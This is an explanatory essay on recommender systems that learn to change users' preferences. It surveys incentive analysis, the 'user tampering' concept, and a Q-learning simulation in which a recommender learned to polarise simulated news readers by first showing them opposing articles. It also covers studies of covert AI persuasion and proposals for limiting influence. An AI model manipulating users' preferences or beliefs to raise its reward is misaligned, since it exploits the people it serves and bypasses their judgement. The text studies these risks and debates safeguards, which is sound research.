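Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of the result. In their model, a person has a cognitive state (preferences, beliefs, emotions and so on) that determines how they evaluate each thing the system does, and the system's actions can change that state. Reinforcement learning recommenders, they argue, in effect maximise

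$$R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1})$$

where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at that step, $R_{\theta_t}$ is how they evaluate things in that state, and $H$ is the number of steps that count. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so someone the system has already changed supplies the later rewards.

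Their theorem covers two cognitive states where the change from one to the other is certain and irreversible. If the changed person yields even a slightly higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person could, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. The recommender loses reward once, when it makes the change, and gains at every step afterwards. In their illustration, a user hates the first conspiracy video, for a reward of −100, but it turns them into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. The total reward is zero after the second video and positive from the third.

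Irreversibility matters here. If opinions drift back, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, the change needs constant upkeep and may never pay for itself.

A longer horizon favours influence that loses clicks at first but recovers them later, and it can remove the reward for influence that raises clicks only in the short term. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but leads people to distrust the recommendations. A myopic recommender keeps choosing clickbait, while one that counts later clicks can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

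### How well the premises hold

The experiments with people only partly support the first premise. Weeks of unfamiliar music seem to have changed listeners' attitudes, but slanted menus of political videos hardly changed viewers' attitudes. Russell would answer that each nudge is small but people receive hundreds a day, day after day. Small effects add up if they last and point in the same direction. But if people also drift back between sessions, the total effect levels off, and nobody has measured which happens on a real platform over months.

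The second premise is almost certainly true in a weak form, since someone who loves football will find more to click on in most apps than someone who loves medieval seals. Russell claims more specifically that platforms profit from *predictable* people. *Discovering Agents* repeats the political version of this claim, that extreme views make users' clicks easier to predict and so give the system an incentive to push users towards those views. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may also be easier to predict.

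Making a user more predictable does not by itself increase clicks. A user who ignores every political post is perfectly predictable but never clicks on one. Predictability helps the recommender when there is something the user will reliably click on, so changing users benefits it only if the change raises the click rate it can achieve.

Extreme content is also hard to use as evidence of long-term planning. If inflammatory posts already get the most clicks from people as they are, a myopic recommender will show them too, and planning isn't needed to explain them. The distinctive sign of planning would be a recommender that gives up clicks now to get more later, as with the first two showings of B.

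Russell described social media algorithms as learning to maximise the long-term rate of clicking. This was probably wrong about the industry in 2021, because most platforms still trained their algorithms for the immediate response. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google Research argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that training for the immediate response significantly reduces users' long-term benefit. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) still described reinforcement learning as scarce in the largest recommenders. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports no known reinforcement learning method at Pinterest's scale that explicitly targets long-term return visits while also solving the problems of scale and of identifying which recommendation caused a visit.

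Kuaishou's retention system, which Cai and colleagues described in 2023, does reward later visits, so the third premise holds for some very large services. Others are moving in that direction by gentler means. Wang and colleagues use rewards from later in the session because they arrive sooner and in much greater numbers than records of who came back, and they report gains in retention as well as engagement. (Engineers who choose between myopic models by their results over several weeks can also bring in a longer horizon without meaning to.)

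The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because a reward for changing people has no effect unless the system can discover it during training. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a kind of influence takes $N$ steps, a system trained over a shorter horizon can't carry it out during training. Even with a long enough horizon, the training data or simulator must also contain the effect.

*RecoMind*, a system from Pinterest, shows how a simulator can limit what a recommender learns. Ben Ayed and colleagues train the recommender on simulated sessions, using an existing one-step model to predict how the user will respond to each item. The simulated state consists of a fixed summary of the user's interests and a list of recent items with the user's responses. After each recommendation, the simulator updates only the list, and the session ends when the user exits.

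The recommender can therefore learn that a funny clip now makes another one more welcome in five minutes, but not that a month of football clips makes someone a football fan, because the simulation doesn't include that process. Planning within the session still increased engagement in a live test on a video platform. The number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and session depth rose by 4.71% among sessions with at least ten interactions. The test did not measure whether people's tastes changed.

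Training on logs has a different weakness. Matveev and colleagues correct for the old recommender's choices with the same kind of probability ratio as Chen and colleagues, but multiply the ratios for successive steps of the session. These products vary too much over many steps, so they experiment with limiting the number of factors. With few factors, training credits a recommendation largely with what followed it under the *old* recommender's later choices, so it would have trouble learning the value of a long, coordinated campaign that the old recommender never ran.

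The obstacles to the fourth premise are therefore practical, and better models of users would reduce them. Russell expects the problem to grow because a system that knew people had minds and particular susceptibilities could change them far more effectively. He was more cautious about existing platforms, telling the World Economic Forum that the available data were suggestive but not conclusive, and that the companies kept the facts private.

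### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram can help determine whether a recommender's design gives it an incentive to change people's preferences, even when we don't know how malleable people are. The diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem, with squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it makes that decision.

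*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains the idea with the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Illness and the online option both affect attendance, which in turn affects the results. The lecturer would like to eliminate illness but can't. The lecturer can, however, influence attendance, and through it the results, by deciding whether to put the lecture online.

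Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. In their recommendation example, the system chooses posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. There is an incentive to control some variable $X$, such as the user's opinions, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is some alternative choice $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \mathbf{pa}\right]$$

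Here $U$ is the total reward and $\mathbf{pa}$ is the information available to the system when it chooses. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if it made the same choice but $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$. The comparison isolates the part of a choice's value that comes from its effect on $X$.

Showing topic B ten times brings 6.5 expected clicks. Now suppose the first showing of B still has a 0.3 chance of a click but changes the user's taste the way showing topic A would have. The taste for B then starts to grow one showing later, and the total falls to 6.0. The first showing's effect on the user's preference therefore adds half an expected click.

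One can often tell from the arrows alone whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$, meaning that some choice of numbers would create one, if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a reward. Even with such a path, the actual numbers may not create the incentive. For example, when the user's taste for B can't rise above 0.5, the arrows are all still there, but the best policy is to show A forever and changing the taste for B gains nothing.

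Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strengths of incentives. It also doesn't cover side effects. If a recommender shows cooking videos only because they get clicks today, and the videos turn the user into a keen cook, the recommender has shaped the user's preferences without any instrumental control incentive.

The analysis also depends on how accurately the diagram represents the system. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives an example in which one diagram of a recommender suggests no incentive to control opinions, but a fuller diagram, under one plausible interpretation, shows the system adapting to how its recommendations influence people. The paper concludes that the graphical test is reliable only when the rules governing the other variables do not depend on anything else in the system.

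### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply this method to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Their diagram includes the user's hidden interests, written $\theta^T$, which the recommender never observes directly. It contains a path that designers want, from a recommendation to the user's recorded behaviour and on to the reward. It also contains this one:

$$A_x \rightarrow \theta^T_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

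The recommendation at step $x$ affects the user's interests, which affect how the user responds to the next recommendation, which determines the next reward. A change in interests can't affect the reward any sooner than that. With a discount factor of zero, training ignores later rewards, so this incentive to change the user's interests disappears, although the recommendation may change them just as much.

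Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages. It is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal of affecting the user's interests at some point. This requires that its recommendations can change those interests and that the change raises its expected reward. The path in the diagram is necessary for such a goal but doesn't guarantee it.

Learnable tampering may still never occur, because training might not find it. The other definition therefore concerns the policy that the recommender has actually learned, $\pi$. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is at least one state $s_t$ in which the two differ:

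$$\pi(s_t) = a_t \quad \text{and} \quad \pi'(s_t) \neq a_t$$

In the example of topics A and B, the recommender that plans ten showings ahead exploits user tampering. It learns to show B, but if B's click rate were fixed at 0.3, the same training would teach it to show A.

The definition covers any policy that takes advantage of changes in preference, whether or not anyone would object to the changes, so it is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose people tire of a song when they hear it too often. A recommender that plans ahead will play the song less often. If listening didn't affect how much people liked the song, the recommender would play it every time. So if liking a song counts as a preference, a recommender that tries not to bore people is exploiting user tampering.

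Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that a recommender that polarises its users is tampering with transitions, not with the reward function. Users are part of the recommender's environment, and polarising them changes how that environment moves from one state to the next. A click still scores 1, but the user is now more likely to click. In reward-function tampering, the recommender would change the scoring rule itself, for example by editing the score for a click.

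Carroll and colleagues describe much the same situation as a change in the *person's* reward function, because they treat engagement as the person's evaluation of the content shown. The two descriptions are compatible, since the software's scoring rule can stay fixed while the person's evaluations change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider four proposed solutions to reward-function tampering and reject three of them for recommenders because they assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with does not affect what the system observes next. In recommendation, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which affect the clicks the recommender learns from. The fourth solution would score recommendations against a model of the user's preferences instead of the user's actual behaviour.

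### A recommender that learned to polarise

To see whether a learning system would find and use such an opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation of political news. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns 1 for every click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. Training used five types of user, who started with these chances of clicking:

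| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender's input is six running totals, which count how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on. The input doesn't include the user's type.

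The simulated users also follow a rule that the recommender doesn't know. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on *left-wing* articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more polarised. They capped the click chances at 0.75, because users who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic. (The formula in their appendix has a cap of 1.0.)

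The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each possible action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. They chose basic Q-learning over the neural-network version common in industry because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. If the system had learned not to tamper, they could have been confident that tampering didn't increase long-run reward.

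They then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it recommends left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which lets it identify the user's type. In the second quarter, it mainly recommends right-wing articles, which these users rarely click on. For most of the second half, it recommends left-wing articles, which they now click on more often than they did at the start. With right-wing users, it does the reverse.

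The polarising rule has no effect on the centrist, and the policy follows that user's initial preferences. This makes the centrist a useful comparison, because the same training didn't produce a policy that gave up early reward where doing so couldn't increase later reward. The three phases also appeared with four types of user that were absent from training, including an "extremely left" user who started at 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others. Retraining the recommender several times gave much the same policy.

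The systems described here learn to change users by accident, but an operator could also build one to do so deliberately. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewards simulated recommenders for manipulating users' political beliefs, and *Influencing Bandits* (2024) presents algorithms designed to steer a population's preferences.

The obvious objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into the simulation. An algorithm that provably converges on the best policy will give up some clicks now if doing so gains more later, and the simulation's rule makes the initial loss small. Showing a right-wing article to the strong-left user loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 recommendations still to come, the algorithm recovers that loss if the article raises the user's liking for left-wing articles by about 4%.

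The rule also leaves out reactions that could counteract the recommender's influence. The simulated users never find an opposing article persuasive, never drift back to their old views and never quit in annoyance. More generally, *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* criticises recent models of changing preferences for their thin psychological basis and implausible predictions. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that they greatly simplified the phenomenon and that their simulation reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform.

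The objection is right about the first premise, because the simulation is no evidence that real people respond in this way. But it provides some evidence for the fourth, because the recommender learned the effect without any description of it, from only counts of articles and clicks, within episodes of 30 steps. However, the recommender chose between three sources, not hundreds of millions of items, and it could experiment on simulated users as often as training required. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it remained untested whether the neural-network version would do the same at scale.

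Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude one, similar to a bandit, that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then always picks the source with the best click rate so far. The crude policy earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the tampering policy even though another policy would have done about as well. Q-learning maximises total reward regardless of how the recommender obtains it, so a tiny advantage is enough to make the recommender polarise people.

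The same result is encouraging for anyone who wants to forbid tampering, because it suggests that a ban might reduce clicks very little. A rough calculation supports this. If the strong-left user's taste doesn't change, that user can provide at most 12 expected clicks over 30 recommendations. If tampering has brought the user to the 0.75 cap by the halfway point, the last 15 recommendations yield 11.25 expected clicks. The first half, with its profiling and unpopular articles, might add two or three more, so tampering would gain only a couple of clicks overall.

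The comparison is imperfect, however, because about a third of the crude policy's ten random recommendations come from the opposing side. The policy therefore polarises users a little by chance, and some of its reward probably comes from that. A better test would use a policy that never shows anyone the opposing source, or retrain the recommender with the polarising rule switched off. Kasirzadeh and Evans report neither, so it remains uncertain how much reward a recommender would lose by giving up tampering, even for the simulation's own five users.

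## Which changes of preference are acceptable

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering covers a recommender that stops playing a song for a while so that listeners don't tire of it, and hardly anyone would object to that. So even proof that a recommender benefits from changing people would not settle whether the change was acceptable. Four hypothetical users show why this question is hard to answer.

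A listener starts out liking soft pop. Each week the app adds songs with a little more saxophone, and a year later the listener loves jazz. A local news viewer gets slightly angrier clips each week, until they are furious with half the country. Another person tells a video app that they wish they enjoyed exercise. The app mixes short workouts into their feed, and by spring they look forward to the workouts. A nine-year-old with few settled tastes comes to love toy-unboxing videos because the app offers them every afternoon.

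Most people would probably welcome the jazz and the exercise, object to the outrage and feel uneasy about the toys. But the recommender may have done the same thing each time, moving in small steps towards items that held the person's attention longer.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues made the difficulty precise by comparing their example of a user who becomes a conspiracy theorist with one in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is slumped on the couch, to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates each nudge at 100, the same rating the user gives each conspiracy video after becoming a conspiracy theorist. The two problems have identical states, actions, rewards and transitions, so any rule based only on these must approve both changes or reject both. One could reply that the model omits whatever makes the conspiracy theories bad. Carroll and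 colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could list and measure everything relevant in a setting as open-ended as social media.

### What might make a change objectionable

The system's purpose may provide some of the missing information. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) count a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not attribute a mind to the software, and they hold its designers responsible. Considering intent as well as incentives separates a reliable pattern from an accident, such as when a system angers a user once while trying out random items.

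Henry Ashton has proposed four conditions for intent: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish when a recommender's model of its users is implicit in its parameters. Purpose is also a poor guide to what people object to. Software that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A myopic recommender with no incentive to change the news viewer could still, as a side effect, make the viewer just as furious.

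*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention to an AI from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the AI's foreseeable effects. A test based on foreseeable effects would cover the myopic recommender, but it is closer to a test of negligence than of intent, and it depends on which effects count as harm.

Concealment may matter more than purpose, because people who know what a system is doing to them can refuse. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person notices and accepts it, coercion if the person notices but doesn't accept it, and manipulation if the person doesn't notice it.

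Experiments with AI agents suggest that people often don't notice when they are being influenced. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), agents argued for a particular outcome. When the agents used participants' personal context, participants ranked the options differently (odds ratios of 2.04 to 2.53 on three measures), but the researchers detected almost no change in how participants judged the agents. Participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also gave manipulative and neutral agents similar ratings. A feed presents no argument, so its influence may be even harder to notice.

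Openness doesn't make influence acceptable, though. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work on someone who sees what is happening. Similarly, a viewer may know that an app promotes outrage for profit and still get angry every night. A test that rejects hidden influence also rules out too much. Few users understand how a recommender works, so almost all its influence is hidden from them, including harmless influence such as suggesting more saxophone music.

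A test based on harm gives the expected answers for jazz and outrage. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. This definition can cover damage that builds up slowly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a missed chance to do the laundry that turns into years of scrolling.

But people disagree about what makes someone better off. Suppose the news viewer has become angry about a real injustice and now campaigns against it. They sleep worse, but they may be right to campaign. A change can also be objectionable without making anyone worse off. For example, making organ donation the default on registration forms can greatly increase registrations, partly because opting out takes effort. One can object to bypassing people's judgement in this way, even for a good cause.

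Letting people judge for themselves avoids some of this argument. As Carroll and colleagues report, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. The jazz listener, who couldn't have known in advance what loving jazz would be like, would easily meet this test, but so would the furious viewer, who now thinks everyone else is unaware of what is going on. People approve more reliably the more completely a system has changed them, so the test protects them least from the most effective influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for how a system's objectives can become part of a user's own preferences through long interaction.

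Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, therefore asks for agreement both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues extend this condition to a whole policy $\pi$. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every state of mind $\theta$ that the person could reach,

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as the person would judge it from state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. The condition requires that no version of the person would rather the system had left them alone. This rules out creating the conspiracy theorist and nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. In several of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets the condition.

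Carroll and colleagues point out that weighing the versions of a person against each other leads to an endless contest of ratings. The original person might rate becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 to reflect how bad it is, but the convert could then raise their own ratings in reply.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that requiring unambiguous desirability would often favor inaction in practice. They would instead accept a policy if the person, judging by their final preferences, had little wish to change how they came to hold them. This condition would again allow a policy that produces the furious viewer, so it depends heavily on the separate limits on influence they combine with it.

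The person who wanted to enjoy exercise had asked for the change in advance, which justifies the app's influence much better than later approval alone would. People can often say what influence they would accept. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, and many wanted to make their own decisions. On other matters, such as AI sounding human, some people made exceptions when the user had asked for it.

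But consent given in advance can commit people to something they turn out to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will dislike the life if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original wish will make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he is. Letting him withdraw his consent would solve this, but the same rule would let a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food undo that request by later telling it to order some.

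A child's consent carries less weight than an adult's, and a child may have no settled earlier taste to return to. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence, which could make them easier for a recommender to shape. Yet parents and schools deliberately shape children's tastes, and few people think they should stop. The problem with the toy videos seems to be that they crowd out other things the child might have come to like. Kanwal and Tran recommend preserving a person's future options when preferences are uncertain or unstable, and that advice suits this case well.

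### Influence compared with what?

Judging whether a recommender has influenced or harmed someone requires a baseline, the course their preferences would otherwise have taken. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline, so a policy influences a person if it makes some path of their preferences more or less likely than doing nothing would. This is fairly easy to apply to an assistant that can stay silent, but a feed has to show something. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask whether "no recommender" means random items, a reverse-chronological list, a competitor's app or no platform at all.

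The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the listener's liking for jazz, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.2 to 0.5 over a year of using the app.

| Baseline | Liking for jazz under the baseline | Measured influence of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| A year of random songs | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| A year of a trusted radio editor's playlists | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Compared with the editor's playlists, the app has held the listener back.

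Using people's initial preferences as the baseline avoids having to guess what would have happened otherwise. But in their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude", because tastes change without a recommender too. It would penalize a news service for teaching its readers something, and a system optimized to score well on it would act to keep people's preferences as they were. The 2024 paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a man wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

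To allow for ordinary change, Carroll and colleagues propose a baseline of "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes a person would undergo if they knew about all the available content and could take it in without a recommender's narrow selection. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers substitute a user who gets random recommendations. They then measure the distance between the two courses of preference as

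$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is what those preferences would have been under the random feed. If the furious viewer values a clip at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 after a year of random clips, the clip adds 0.7 to the distance. In the researchers' simulation, the items that users chose under a reinforcement-learning recommender were worth 7.49 by their preferences at the time, but −1.09 by the preferences a random feed would have given them. (The researchers had designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would shift preferences.)

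However, a random feed also influences preferences. Its content depends on what people upload, so a flood of spam would change everyone's "natural" tastes. Real users might find the feed so dull that they left. In simulation, the random feed moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Natural shifts could also make people more polarised, in which case staying close to them would not be desirable.

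Designers could instead choose a policy they trust. Kanwal and Tran don't prescribe one, but they suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Under the 2022 framework of Carroll and colleagues, designers can also specify changes they regard as safe. A large departure from these changes is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove harm.

A trusted policy can be a more realistic baseline than a random feed, but tutors and editors have their own tastes, and this measure counts their influence as zero. A company could even choose last year's recommender as the baseline. If it updated the baseline every year, each small change would pass while the total change kept growing. The expected course can also be harmful, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for people whose existing path involves addiction or violence.

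### Preferences about preferences

A baseline can show how much a recommender has changed someone's preferences, but an acceptable change, such as a new interest in jazz, may be just as large as an unacceptable one, such as a new appetite for outrage. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They conclude that any solution must account for meta-preferences, people's preferences about which preferences to have or how those may change.

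Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Wishes about future tastes are separate, because a person can feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it. Ashton and Franklin give the example of disliking mushrooms but wishing to like them more. People also care about how their preferences change. A listener might be glad to pick up jazz from a friend's records but resent an app that quietly added it to their feed.

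Meta-preferences help with several of the hard cases. The person who asked for exercise videos wanted both the result and the method. The news viewer, if asked a year earlier, would probably have refused to become so angry. The listener may have had no opinion about coming to love jazz but still had a general wish to broaden their taste, which could cover changes nobody had described to them. The 2024 model of Carroll and colleagues can't express such wishes directly, because its rewards depend on what the system does and not on the change from one set of preferences to another, but they suggest extending it.

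Ashton and Franklin would have the recommender ask users for permission before changing their preferences. If it could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could warn them, much as film classifications help viewers avoid content that would upset them. Warning users about every item would be awkward, since a single clip may have no noticeable effect even when a year of clips has a large one. Asking about a direction of change, such as more jazz over the next few months, seems more workable.

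Ashton and Franklin are probably right that a platform can't identify most welcome changes without knowing what people want to become. But that knowledge isn't always enough, because someone might wish to hate a minority more wholeheartedly, and a platform shouldn't help them. A platform can also limit its influence before it knows what each user wants.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this kind. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ the recommender's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy. The gap between the preferences expected under the two policies is

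$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran allow a policy only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{for every } t$$

The budget for cumulative influence is $B$, and the largest shift allowed in a single step is $\delta_{\max}$. The concern is large or rapid changes caused mainly by the system. One example is a feed of short, fast videos that gradually shortens people's attention spans.

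The formula doesn't limit the speed of change. Suppose the listener's liking for jazz would have stayed at 0.2 under the baseline, but the app raises it by 0.02 a session for 20 sessions, to 0.6. The gap grows to 0.4, and the gaps over the 20 sessions add up to 4.2. If the app instead has no effect for 19 sessions and produces the whole change in the 20th, the largest gap is still 0.4, so $\delta_{\max}$ doesn't distinguish the sudden change from the slow one. The gaps then add up to only 0.4, so the sudden change uses less than a tenth as much of the budget. To limit speed, the formula would need to cap how much the gap changes from one session to the next, which is 0.02 in the slow case and 0.4 in the sudden one.

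Comparing averages can also miss influence. If a recommender is equally likely to push a moderate to the left or to the right by the same amount, their expected position doesn't move and the gap is zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would fix this. Kanwal and Tran present their formula as a starting point and leave open the choice of distance, baseline and limits.

A budget limits preference change regardless of its direction. It could slow the news viewer's slide into outrage without the platform having to decide which politics are acceptable. But it would slow the change in the jazz listener's taste just as much, and it could stop the exercise app from doing what its user asked. That user would need some way to raise the limit, so the platform would still have to learn their meta-preferences.

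### Learning what people want to want

Clicks are a poor guide to meta-preferences, because people also click on things they wish they didn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how hard it is for users to correct, through their behaviour, what the system wrongly infers from their clicks. In the paper's model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part determines for how long.

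Suppose someone at work wants calm music, which they would listen to for 4 minutes on average, but they would listen to a distracting favourite singer for 10. If they always accept the singer, an algorithm that maximises engagement will not offer calm music. To change that, they have to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, and they give up some enjoyment each time they refuse. This is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a signal of disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. The model assumes that interests stay fixed throughout a session, so it addresses how a system can learn people's wishes, not how to keep the system from changing them.

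Platforms can also ask users about their preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. Ashton and Franklin would show users what the system has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether the inference is right. Under either proposal, a company may have to act on users' answers even when doing so reduces engagement.

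Meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about what to prefer, can change too. Ashton and Franklin argue that they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change both. But they admit that a recommender could first change people's meta-preferences so that they approve of later changes to their ordinary preferences. Nobody knows how easy this would be. Training a recommender to satisfy stated wishes could also give it a new incentive to change those wishes, since a user who wants to spend three hours a day on the app is easier to keep there than one who wants to spend twenty minutes.

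*Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends measuring influence as a change from an initial judgement. A platform could similarly record what people want when they join, before the feed has affected them. If it used those answers as limits on the recommender, changing people's later answers would not increase the recommender's reward. But early answers go out of date, as the poet's did, so the platform would have to ask again and compare the new answers with the old ones.

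If the person who wanted to enjoy exercise gives the same answer in January and June, that is good evidence that they welcomed the change. If the news viewer defends in June what they would have dreaded in January, neither answer is decisive, but the conflict is a reason to slow the recommender down and investigate. The platform may learn very little from the child's answer in January, so parents and regulators would have to decide how much the feed may shape the child's tastes.

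## Why short-sighted recommenders still shape preferences

Limits on influence would matter less if a recommender earned no reward from changing people's preferences. The simplest way to arrange that is to set the discount factor to zero, because a change in preferences can affect only later rewards. If two videos each have a 0.4 chance of a click tonight, a myopic recommender scores them equally, even if one would leave the user hooked on its subject.

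Making a recommender short-sighted removes its incentive to change people's preferences, but the content it shows them can change those preferences anyway. The incentive can also return, because some training procedures that seem short-sighted still favour policies that produce better results later.

### Drift without an incentive

Suppose a user's chance of clicking on topic A starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.02 each time A appears, while topic B stays at 0.30. A myopic recommender keeps showing A because A is more likely to get the next click, and after ten showings the chance of a click on A has reached 0.70. This isn't user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the same training would have led to the same choices if A's appeal had stayed fixed. But the user's taste has changed, and the change affects what they see next. A new topic with a 0.60 chance of a click would have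 displaced A at the start, but not after ten showings.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates this process with 100 items. The recommender shows five of them at each of 5,000 time steps. The user's interest in each item is a number, and a higher number makes a click more likely. For about half the items, a click raises interest by a small step and a failure to click lowers it by the same amount. For the rest, a click lowers interest, as if the user had had enough, and a failure to click raises it by the same amount. If an item with the largest upward step starts with a 73% chance of a click, that chance typically reaches about 91% after 200 showings and more than 99% after 500.

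Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders by how fast the user's interests moved away from where they began:

| Recommender | How it picks the five items | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest upward step after a click | Fastest |
| Oracle | Those the user likes most at that moment | Second |
| Thompson sampling (a bandit) | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw of plausible values | Third |
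| Upper confidence bound (a bandit) | Those with the best click rates, plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth |
| Random | By chance | Slowest |

The Oracle is a perfect myopic recommender because it bases its recommendations only on the user's exact current interests. It still narrowed both its recommendations and the user's strongest interests to a handful of items, as did the two bandits. Jiang and colleagues describe the Optimal Oracle as maximising long-run engagement, which would make it the only recommender in the table that plans ahead. It is only a rough stand-in for a planning recommender, because its choices don't depend on whether the user likes an item to begin with, and it drives some interests down. Still, the ranking suggests that planning would speed up the drift, which would happen even without it.

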